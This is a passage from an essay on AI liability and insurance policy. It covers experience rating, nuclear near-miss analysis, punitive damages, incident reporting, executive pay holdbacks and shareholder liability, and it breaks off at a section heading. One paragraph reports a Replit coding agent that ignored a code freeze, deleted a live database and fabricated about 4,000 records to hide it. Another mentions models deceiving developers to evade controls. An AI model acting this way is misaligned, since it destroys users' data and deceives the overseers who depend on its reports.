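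Prices that respond only to losses can also change too late. Trout writes that American insurers used to include terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and that attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars hardly changed this. After September 11, 2001, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

With AI, even a recent record may describe a model that nobody uses anymore. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing a system, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. In the example, a record of small incidents has a weight of 87 percent after eight months, but no model will last long enough to have a meaningful record of catastrophes.

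### When employers pay for their own injuries

Much of the evidence on whether experience rating improves safety comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. In the United States, a large employer's premium depends heavily on its past claims, while a very small employer mostly pays its industry's average rate. The economist John Ruser found in 1985 that when states raised benefits, reported injuries rose less in industries with larger workplaces, where employers bore more of the cost. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that citations and penalties do.

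Much of this research counts claims or reported injuries, though, and an employer can reduce both without making anyone safer, by contesting claims or discouraging workers from filing them. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and reported in 2002 that experience rating encouraged the firms to improve safety and also to manage claims more aggressively. Some of the measured fall in injuries is therefore probably a fall in reporting, and it's hard to know how much.

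Trout cites similar behavior in other kinds of insurance. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination suits have mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued, and cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information.

A more encouraging example comes from American drivers who let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became another 30 percent safer. Because the insurer monitored how they drove, they couldn't earn the discount by not reporting a crash.

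### Inspections in place of accident records

Nuclear insurers also assess how a plant operates before anything fails. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover for reactors, inspect each site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), another of Trout's papers, adds that nuclear insurers use causal risk models, which trace how one failure could lead to another.

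According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have adjusted premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the average liability premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 40 percent change would be about $440,000 a year, which would hardly persuade an operator to buy an expensive safety system. The same percentage of the hypothetical developer's $990 million fee would be $396 million, enough to pay for a large safety program.

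It's less clear how well such ratings measure the danger of a catastrophe. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from INPO, the industry body that inspects plants. This is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but it mainly shows that different inspectors agree, and they could all be overlooking the same flaw.

For AI, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use two kinds of test. Performance evaluations estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, while red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, shows how badly it can fail. Both test the current model, so they avoid the problem of outdated records. But if a good score were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, developers would train their models to pass, so the tests would have to be secret and change often.

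### Measuring how close an event came

A regulator can also learn from accidents that almost happened. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate the chance that an event at a real plant, such as a generator failure, would have led to core damage. They generally call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

American nuclear operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that analysts screened out 141 of these and found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection of a problem for which the operator had filed no event report. One of the ten was a power loss at a Texas reactor in July, which had about a four-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage.

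An AI regulator could turn such estimates into charges by multiplying the chance of catastrophe by the damage it would cause. If an event had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming the trillion-dollar accident, the developer would pay $1 million. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would pay $100 million. These charges would have to replace part of the yearly fee, or the developer would pay twice for the same risk.

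It is hard to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have become a catastrophe. Nuclear analysts know which pumps, valves and generators would have to fail next, and they have decades of data on how often such parts fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's mistake could grow into a national blackout. Two careful analysts might give estimates a hundred times apart, and the resulting charges would differ by just as much.

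### Do small incidents predict large ones?

Even in nuclear power, the number of incidents is a poor measure of danger. Hunter reports that American plants had 74 accident precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. An earlier Nuclear Regulatory Commission report lists a 2002 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as the most recent with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage. A flat charge per precursor would give operators little reason to concentrate on preventing the worst ones.

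Some small failures are steps toward a large accident. Both of the worst events in that decade began with a loss of outside power. Plants keep diesel generators for this emergency, and generator failures were among the most common kinds in the precursors. A generator's failure during a routine test is therefore evidence about a possible catastrophe.

Other small incidents provide very little information about the risk of a catastrophe. Preventing slips and falls did little to prevent the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

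AI incidents also vary in this way. Trout and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which a court made the airline honor. That mistake has little to do with losing control of a model. They also describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that was told to freeze all changes, but deleted a live database and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover this up. The Replit incident deserves far more attention, whatever it cost, because a much worse accident could also begin with an agent ignoring an instruction and hiding the result.

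Incident rates can even fall while the danger grows. AIUC estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per use fell by about 80 percent, but the worst cases went from invented refunds to wrongful death suits. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy. On these estimates, only a fee based on the number of incidents would have discouraged developers from scaling, because it would have quadrupled while a fee based on incidents per use would have fallen by 80 percent.

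The right discount for a good record depends on how closely catastrophe risk tracks small-incident risk across developers. In the credibility example, the developer with 20 small incidents has an estimated incident rate 45 percent below average. If catastrophe risk varied among developers as much as small-incident risk and the two were perfectly correlated, that developer should get 45 percent off its $990 million fee, or about $450 million. The discount would fall to about $135 million with a correlation of 0.3, and to zero with no correlation. Measuring the correlation directly would take many catastrophes, so the government would have to rely on engineers' judgment about which incidents resemble the start of one.

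### Punitive damages for a near catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts respond to near misses by adding punitive damages to a victim's compensation when the developer's conduct also risked a disaster too large to insure.

Suppose the invented developer has no backstop, so the trillion-dollar accident leaves victims with expected unpaid losses of $900 million a year. Suppose also that the flaw behind this accident has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a small accident with $50 million in damage. To cover the expected unpaid losses, a court would have to award $18 billion in punitive damages each time the small accident happened.

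Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would refuse a $200 million safeguard that halved the chance of both accidents, because it would save only $50 million a year in expected damages. With punitive damages, the safeguard would save another $450 million a year, so the developer would buy it. But if the warning accident had only a 0.5 percent chance each year, the punitive award would have to be $180 billion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

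The constitutional problem Trout raises looks serious, because $18 billion is 360 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. In 1993 it had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone a catastrophe might have hurt.

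Trout also doubts that courts could find small harms that reliably accompany uninsurable risks. If courts picked the wrong harms, a developer could save $450 million a year by halving small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Erratic jury estimates would be just as damaging. A jury that put the chance of disaster at one in 500 instead of one in 50 would award $1.8 billion instead of $18 billion.

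Punitive damages also require an injured plaintiff. If an AI agent nearly blacks out half the country but an engineer stops it in time, there may be nobody who can sue. A charge set by statute wouldn't need a plaintiff, and a technical agency could estimate the danger more consistently than juries, though perhaps no more accurately.

In Trout's scheme, a near miss would affect the fee through the experts' answers to the next survey. A developer could plan for a higher fee more easily than for an $18 billion judgment. But unless the agency set a separate fee for each developer, the responsible developer's rivals would pay for its near miss too.

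### What incident data exist

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois has also adopted a reporting duty.

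These laws will produce less information about near misses than one might expect. Most categories in California's definition of a reportable incident require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that briefly shut down a substation without hurting anybody would usually fall outside the definition. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so insurers can't use them to compare developers. Trout and colleagues point out that much of the data reported under the European Union's AI Act will likewise go only to regulators.

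Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. These cases are valuable for studying how agents fail, but they would be a bad basis for a fee. If the fee were $5 million per case, OpenAI would owe $95 million, while a rival that had published nothing would owe nothing.

Other incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. Trout and colleagues explain that a failing agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. A developer that invests in better monitoring will discover more of these failures, so its record may get worse even though it is being more careful.

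CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to host its proposed two-track incident database, which it calls the cheapest of its four recommendations. Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, plus a voluntary, anonymous database open to individual employees as well as companies. They expect some compulsory reporting to be necessary because developers won't volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations.

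### Charging for incidents or learning about them

Charging a developer for incidents discourages it from reporting them. Suppose a developer discovers a near miss that would cost it $20 million, and thinks investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding out if it doesn't report. Reporting is the better choice only if the extra penalty for hiding the incident is more than $180 million. Congress could set a penalty that high, or add loss of cover. But for an $18 billion charge, the extra penalty would have to be more than $162 billion, which exceeds everything the developer owns. A small accident with victims is harder to hide, but the developer would still control most of the evidence that the accident had nearly become a catastrophe.

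Aviation deals with this conflict by protecting people who report. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names from reports before sharing them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations get no such protection. Trout and colleagues consider such reporting systems highly effective at improving safety. But a report without a name can't affect anyone's premium, so these systems can't support experience rating even though they help people learn from incidents.

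Anesthesiologists found another way to learn from mistakes without punishing disclosure. Since the 1980s, malpractice insurers have shared claims with a research project run by the doctors' professional society, which studies a case only after it has closed. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices, so the discount didn't depend on how few claims a doctor reported. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major reason. This method would work more slowly for AI, since a lawsuit can outlast several generations of models.

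A backstop could use different information for different parts of the credibility formula. Anonymous reports, including any from peer reviews by an industry mutual, could help estimate the industry average. Inspections, tests and accidents that injured someone could determine each developer's own rate. A near miss could count against a developer if inspectors found it first, but not if the developer had reported it promptly. Some careless developers would then pay too little, but that may be acceptable in order to learn about dangers that several developers share.

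The Trump administration has tried both threats and leniency within two months. In October 2026, its AI task force warned developers to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On November 12, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The officials said the old standards might discourage companies from sharing important information.

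The change follows the same reasoning as aviation's system, but the protection is much less certain. A pilot knows the conditions for protection before filing a report, while the task force has only advised agencies to be lenient, and for a limited time. The advice also applies only to regulators, so a developer that reports an incident could still face lawsuits from the people it harmed. Its lawyers may therefore still recommend saying as little as possible.

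## Can losses be made to reach executives and shareholders?

A retention or a fine takes money from the company, but the people who decide to train a larger model or skip a test may lose much less than the company does. Under limited liability, someone who buys $1 million of a developer's shares can lose at most $1 million, however much damage the developer causes. An executive who has already sold her shares can lose even less. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors. They would keep that money even if one of OpenAI's models later caused a disaster.

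Shareholders can sue directors and officers for failing to oversee a company, but the company or its insurer usually pays. American companies can promise to cover their directors' legal costs and some damages, provided the directors acted in good faith. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays many of the claims that the company can't. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found that outside directors of public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money in 13 cases over 25 years.

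Boeing's 737 MAX crashes are an example of how far losses from a safety failure reach directors and executives. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, forfeited stock worth about $14.6 million when he lost his job, but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

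Managers risk losing their jobs, and they can't spread that risk as shareholders can. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, accept that this might make managers too cautious about accidents that would happen soon. But they doubt that managers worry much about harm that will appear after their own departure.

### Holding pay back and taking it back

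The simplest remedy is deferral, in which the company awards a bonus now but pays it years later. If something goes wrong in the meantime, the company can cancel the unpaid part. A clawback, which recovers a bonus already paid, is harder because the executive may have spent the money and can fight the claim in court.

| Rule | What triggers it | Pay at risk | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock exchanges | A correction to the company's accounts | The part of a bonus that the corrected figures would not have earned | 3 financial years |
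| US failed financial firms | The government winds up a large firm under a special procedure | All pay of executives and directors substantially responsible | 2 years, or no limit for fraud |
| UK banks | Misconduct or a failure of risk management | Bonuses, both unpaid and paid | 5 years, or 7 for senior managers |

The stock-exchange rule took effect in 2023. It applies even if the executive did nothing wrong, and the company can't reimburse her or pay for insurance against the loss. But safety failures don't trigger it. An executive who skipped tests before the blackout would keep her whole bonus if the company's accounts were correct. The rule also doesn't cover shares an executive earns just by staying in her job, or apply to companies without listed securities.

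The second rule comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the government has apparently never used it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators closed it under ordinary bank-failure law, which gives them no such power over pay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation instead sued the bank's former officers and directors in January 2025. An AI law could avoid a similar gap by having the power take effect when the backstop first pays out, whether or not the developer has failed.

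In October 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses from seven years to four (*PS21/25*, 2025), the same as for other staff whose decisions could endanger a bank. A bank must defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. The period for recovering bonuses didn't change, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

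The amount a bank can cancel shrinks over a four-year deferral, because the bank can release the deferred part of the bonus gradually. On a £1 million bonus, the bank must hold back £468,000, and it can release £117,000 of that each year. If a bad decision comes to light just after the third payment, only £117,000 of that bonus can still be cancelled. The bank can also cancel unpaid bonuses from other years, and it must consider cutting the pay of managers above the recipient.

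The Prudential Regulation Authority chose a four-year deferral period partly because 70 percent of the bad outcomes it examined had come to light within four years, and fewer than half within three. It also wanted British banks to be able to compete for staff. A country that deferred AI researchers' pay for much longer than its rivals did would face the same pressure to keep its employers competitive, perhaps more strongly, because AI developers compete hard for a small number of people.

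### Has any of this made managers more careful?

The evidence on modern pay rules is thin. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 study by Van Bekkum, which found that banks took less risk when their managers held more "inside debt", meaning pensions and deferred pay that the bank still owed them. But cautious banks may choose to pay people this way. Other studies the paper cites found that bankers whose pay followed ordinary shareholders' returns took too much risk and hid losses. Paying executives in shares therefore isn't enough, because an executive's gains can be very large while her losses are limited to the value of the shares.

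In a 2018 Bank of England laboratory experiment, Qun Harris and colleagues had people choose investments under different bonus schemes. Participants took less risk when they could lose their bonuses after a bad result, but this effect was much weaker when they had to hit a high target to earn any bonus. An AI executive whose pay depends on beating a rival to the next model is in much the same position as the participants who had to hit a high target.

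Managers can also satisfy a clawback rule without running the company any better. Lilian Chan and colleagues studied American companies that adopted clawbacks before stock exchanges required them. These companies manipulated their accounts less, but did more to raise reported profits by other means, such as cutting research spending. If an AI developer reclaimed executives' pay only after a reportable incident, the executives could similarly focus on keeping incidents below the reporting threshold.

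Stronger evidence comes from New England in the 1870s. States had begun to protect a married woman's property from her husband's creditors, so a bank president who married after the change had less of his household's wealth at risk than one who had married earlier. Peter Koudijs and two colleagues found that banks run by the better-protected presidents borrowed more, made riskier loans and lost more capital after the Panic of 1873. The difference was larger when the president had married a rich woman. Since the date of a wedding has little to do with how cautious a banker is, the study is good evidence that managers' own exposure affects the risks they take.

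### A five-year holdback

Suppose the invented developer is worth $300 billion, with $100 billion in assets and $200 billion in expected future profits. Its chief executive receives $40 million in shares each year. If she must keep each award for five years, she will eventually hold five awards worth $200 million in total, or 1/1,500 of the company.

Suppose the company bears the first $10 billion of any loss and the government covers the rest for free. The safeguard that halves the chance of the $50 billion accident costs $60 million but saves the company only $25 million a year, so shareholders don't want it. The chief executive's share of the safeguard's cost is $40,000 a year, and the table shows what she would gain from it.

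| Rule for her shares | Her loss after the $50 billion accident | What the safeguard saves her each year |
|---|---|---|
| She can sell at once, and does | nothing | nothing |
| Five-year holdback, no cancellation | $6.7 million | $17,000 |
| Holdback, with her loss set at one fifteen-hundredth of the damage | $33 million | $83,000 |
| Holdback, with every share cancelled | $200 million | $500,000 |

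A holdback without cancellation gives her the same incentives as the other shareholders, whom the backstop protects, so she rejects the safeguard. With either kind of cancellation, she wants to buy it.

Cancelling every share would make her too careful. She would spend up to $750 million a year of the company's money on a safeguard worth $125 million to society. Cancelling shares in proportion to the damage would avoid this, but her shares would run out at $300 billion of damage, and beyond that she would be as judgment-proof as the company.

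The two versions also affect scaling differently. Suppose doubling in scale would double the chance of every accident and earn the company $800 million a year, of which the executive's share is about $533,000. Under proportional cancellation, her expected loss would rise by about $393,000, so she would still expand. If any accident that reached the backstop cancelled all her shares, the $50 billion and trillion-dollar accidents alone would add $1.2 million to her expected loss, and she would refuse to expand. But the board could reverse that decision by offering her another $1 million a year in salary if the company expanded.

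Shareholders would have good reason to make such an offer, because the safeguard costs them $35 million a year more than it saves them. They might also replace her with somebody bolder, or pay mostly in salary. A law would need to require a minimum holdback, stop the company from compensating executives for cancelled shares, and forbid executives to borrow against their held shares or buy financial contracts that pay out when the share price falls. It would also have to keep the holdback in force after an executive resigned.

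Five years should be long enough for many AI accidents, since companies replace their models quickly and a dangerous one may cause harm within months of its release. It would be too short if, for example, somebody stole a model's weights, or downloaded weights the developer had published, and used them in an attack seven years later.

### The TEPCO executives

A holdback limits what an executive can lose. Shareholders of TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, tried to make executives pay for nearly all of the losses. In 2012, more than 40 shareholders sued five former executives, demanding that they pay the company 22 trillion yen, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*.

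In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four TEPCO executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or about $97 billion, after finding that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. It was the first verdict against TEPCO executives, according to Fortune (2022). The money would have gone to TEPCO, which was repaying the state, and not directly to the people who had lost their homes.

The four executives could not have paid the award. Even if each had owned a billion yen, the company would have collected only 0.03 percent of it. Executives are even less able than their companies to pay for damage on this scale.

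The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025. The case centered on a 2002 government earthquake assessment that indicated a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 meters. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the court still found the tsunami that struck the plant unforeseeable. CNIC's *News Watch* reports that three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had cleared two of the same executives of criminal charges over deaths linked to the disaster. The shareholders said they would appeal, and their lawyer Hiroyuki Kawai argued that under the High Court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety, because earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict.

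TEPCO was strictly liable to victims, while its executives owed money only if they should have foreseen the disaster. An AI executive would struggle to say that nobody had imagined a catastrophe, since frontier developers publish documents about how their models might cause one. But a court could still ask whether she should have foreseen the particular failure, and AI models often fail in new ways. A holdback that depends on the size of the accident avoids that argument and can be applied without a 13-year wait.

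### When bank owners owed more than they had invested

American law once made the shareholders of most banks pay when their bank failed. Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 to the bank's creditors. Congress applied this rule to national banks in 1864, and most of them dropped it in 1937. Many states had similar rules for the banks they regulated.

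Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, found that officials collected $95 million of the $181 million they demanded from shareholders, or 52 percent. In a tenth of the cases, they collected less than 18 percent. Unsecured creditors got back 63 cents on the dollar; they would have got about 53 cents without the shareholders' money.

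Some owners tried to escape liability by transferring their shares to associates who couldn't pay. Over several decades, the courts countered many of these tricks. They let officials pursue the people behind a holding company, charged interest to shareholders who delayed payment, and kept registered owners liable even after they had sold their shares, unless they had tried in good faith to have the bank update its records.

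Double liability may also have persuaded owners to close weak banks early. Of 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 had closed voluntarily. Bank managers often owned many of the shares and knew the most about their bank's condition, so they had good reason to close and pay depositors in full before they owed anything more. Tufts and Tufts report that other researchers see these closures as a sign that the rule worked, though owners also close banks for other reasons. The closures are one of the few signs that extra liability can make a company do less of a risky activity, not just do it more carefully. But a failing bank's accounts usually show some warning, while an AI developer might look healthy until the day of the accident.

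The best comparison of limited and double liability for bank shareholders is by Aldunate and colleagues, who studied about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They compared banks of similar size in pairs of neighboring states, one with limited liability and the other with double liability. Banks with limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into serious trouble. National banks had double liability in every state, so the researchers used them to check that local economic conditions didn't explain the difference.

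It is less clear why these banks did worse. In 1928 they had no more debt and no less cash than the others, so any extra risk must have been in something harder to see, such as the quality of their loans. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money because they knew the shareholders owed nothing more.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions. In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, Grossman (2001) found that double liability reduced risk in ordinary times but didn't guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. One possible reason is that depositors watched their banks less closely when they expected shareholders to cover some of the losses. A government backstop could make businesses that buy AI agents less watchful in the same way.

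Double liability didn't survive the Depression. Many shareholders who had played no part in running the banks received bills when they were already in financial trouble. Their resentment led to a political campaign against the rule, and new federal deposit insurance gave Congress a reason to drop it.

An AI version could not use the old formula, which was based on the shares' face value. A founder may have paid $1,000 for shares that are now worth $30 billion, so doubling what he paid in would cost him only another $1,000. Investors who bought recently would bear nearly all of the extra liability. Basing that liability on the shares' value the day before the accident would avoid this.

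### Making shareholders pay the rest

Hansmann and Kraakman would go much further and make shareholders pay all the damages the company can't, each in proportion to their stake. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay for, an investor with 5 percent of the shares would owe $10 million. Under the rule for ordinary partnerships, a rich partner could owe the entire $200 million if the others had no money.

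Their main argument is that people hurt by a company, unlike its lenders, never agreed to take the risk and couldn't charge for it. They would keep shareholders' liability limited for claims by lenders, and by customers who understood the danger when they signed a contract. After the blackout, the families who lost their heating could therefore claim damages from the developer's shareholders, but the utilities that had bought the agent might not be able to.

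They also show that limited liability can distort a company's size. It often makes companies too small, because a larger company has more assets for victims to seize. But it can make a company too large when the company has a small chance of causing damage far beyond its value, and growth raises that chance faster than it raises output. They give the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal as an example. A frontier AI developer could fit this description even better.

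Whether losses reach shareholders depends largely on which shareholders owe the money. Hansmann and Kraakman propose charging whoever holds the shares when victims file their claims, or earlier if managers already know that claims are very likely. Someone who buys shares after that date owes nothing, so trading can continue. If the debt fell on whoever held shares at the time of the verdict, shareholders would sell to people with no assets first. Courts would also struggle to charge those who held shares when the harm occurred if the damage built up over years.

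One of the three main objections to making shareholders liable is that collecting from thousands of them would cost too much. Supporters of shareholder liability reply that bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of people, that institutions own much of the stock market, and that a court could charge collection costs to anyone who refused to pay. They think damages would seldom exceed a company's value by more than five times, so someone with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would seldom owe more than $25,000.

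That estimate is reasonable for the hypothetical developer, which would leave $900 billion of damage unpaid after the trillion-dollar accident, three times its value. It doesn't hold for the start-up with $1 billion in assets. If the start-up's shares were also worth $1 billion, someone who had invested $10,000 could owe almost $10 million after the same accident.

The law professor Joseph Grundfest raised the more serious objection that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom courts can't reach. Foreign investors could hold the shares, or companies could raise money by selling securities that behave like shares but carry no liability. Replying in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992), Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that courts treat such securities as shares whenever a company uses them to escape liability. For risky industries, they would require perhaps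 60 percent of shareholders to be American residents, institutions with large American assets, or investors from countries that had agreed by treaty to let American courts pursue them.

Both kinds of evasion would be easy for AI developers. Amazon's early investments in Anthropic were convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, although Amazon had ordinary commercial reasons for using them. OpenAI has taken investment from state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic from state-backed funds in Qatar. An American court might find it hard to seize a foreign government's property.

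The remaining objection is that companies would have to pay more to raise money. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this and say it is partly the purpose, because share prices would then reflect the harm a company is likely to cause. They point out that California made shareholders liable in proportion to their stakes from 1849 to 1931 without evident harm to its growth. But large accident claims against shareholders were rare then, so California's experience doesn't show how investors would react to a possible trillion-dollar bill.

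### Who would pay at an AI developer?

Few proposals apply any of this to AI. Trout says insurance might correct managers' interest in short-term profits, and he counts overconfident founders among the AI industry's problems, but his remedy is insurance that the company must buy. The main proposals for an AI backstop also focus on the company.

If the government covered losses above $10 billion for free, shareholder liability would add nothing, because the developer could pay the first $10 billion itself. Shareholder liability would matter if the government had strict recourse and could bill the developer for the rest. After the trillion-dollar accident, the developer would run out of money with $900 billion still owed. The table gives a hypothetical breakdown of who would then pay.

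| Owner | Stake | Owes | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 40% | $360 billion | $360 billion |
| Pension and investment funds | 20% | $180 billion | $180 billion |
| A nonprofit that owns little else | 25% | $225 billion | $5 billion |
| Founders and employees | 15% | $135 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | 100% | $900 billion | $560 billion |

The owners would have $660 billion at stake, including the company's own assets, instead of $100 billion. Halving the chance of this accident would be worth $330 million a year to them, up from $50 million. Doubling the company's scale would raise their total expected loss by $950 million a year, more than the $800 million it would earn, so as a group they would no longer want to expand.

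But the owners might disagree about whether to expand. The technology companies would receive $320 million of the extra profit and expect to lose $516 million. The founders and employees would receive $120 million and expect to lose only about $74 million, because they couldn't pay most of their bill. If the founders controlled the votes, the developer would still expand. Shareholder liability would restrain scaling only if the owners who could pay their bills were able to overrule those who couldn't, or charged the developer more for new capital.

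If investors judged the risk correctly and could spread it, the company's cost of capital would rise only slightly. Their expected payments of $560 million a year would equal about 0.2 percent of its $300 billion value, which investors hoping for a large return on a frontier developer might hardly notice. A cautious investor facing a possible bill of $100 billion would probably demand much more than an extra 0.2 percent a year, or lend the developer money instead of buying shares.

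Employees would be in a harder position. An engineer with $3 million in shares would lose them and then owe $9 million, even if she had spent years warning about the danger. Some employees would sell as soon as they could, and would then have less reason to care about the company's later accidents. Congress could exempt small holdings, but that might encourage the developer to spread its shares among thousands of employees.

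Nonprofit control makes it even harder to put decision-makers' own money at risk. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly received no shares, so there would have been none to hold back from him. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements are meant to let people who don't profit from growth restrain it. They may do so better than a financial penalty could, but they also mean that a penalty would have little effect on the people in charge.

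In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) proposes instead to hold liable whoever controlled the company when it did wrong, even if they owned no shares. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. Owners worldwide would have to accept the authority of American courts, and anyone who failed to pay a judgment could no longer do business in the United States.

This would prevent founders from escaping liability by selling their shares after a reckless decision. But whoever is in control may have much less money than the other owners. If the founders controlled the hypothetical developer, victims could collect at most $15 billion, even if the employees were liable too, compared with $560 billion from all the shareholders. If the nonprofit controlled it, victims could collect $5 billion, and the technology companies that had paid for the training would owe nothing.

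## Do firms take more care when they stand to lose more?

Exposing shareholders and managers to larger losses seems to have made American banks safer, but the people a failing bank hurts most have usually chosen to do business with it. Companies that can injure strangers are a closer comparison for AI. Economists have studied several such industries by finding a law or court ruling that changed what some companies stood to lose, then comparing those companies with others that it affected later or not at all.

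### Texas drillers who had to buy bonds

Oil producers are supposed to plug wells they stop using, because open wells can leak into groundwater. A small producer could instead go bankrupt and leave its wells for the state to plug. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to buy surety bonds, which pay for damage the producer can't cover. The price of a bond depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

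Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule began to apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered dates to compare producers that already had bonds with producers that didn't need them yet.

In the year the rule took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers went out of business, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7 percent. Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate for all producers by 5 to 7 percentage points. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5 percent once they had bonds.

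Environmental damage fell by much more. Departing producers abandoned about 65 percent fewer wells per lease (the right to drill on a piece of land). Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 percent.

These environmental results are less certain than those on exit and output because they mainly compare Texas before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent. He also couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so it isn't clear that the fall happened among the small producers that the law affected most.

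Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. Small producers with the worst environmental records left, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. The larger companies' violations hardly changed. An AI law that pushed out poorly funded developers would make the industry safer in the same way only if the remaining developers were more careful. Those developers would also train the most capable models, so concentrating the business among them could make the worst accident larger.

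Companies can also pass the danger to smaller companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to pass to lower-revenue companies. Wells that change hands keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Smaller companies may run old wells more cheaply, or sellers may want to escape plugging costs of $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A frontier developer could similarly sell an aging model to a company with few assets, so a backstop law would have to specify whether the seller remained liable.

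### Polluters whose parent companies gained protection

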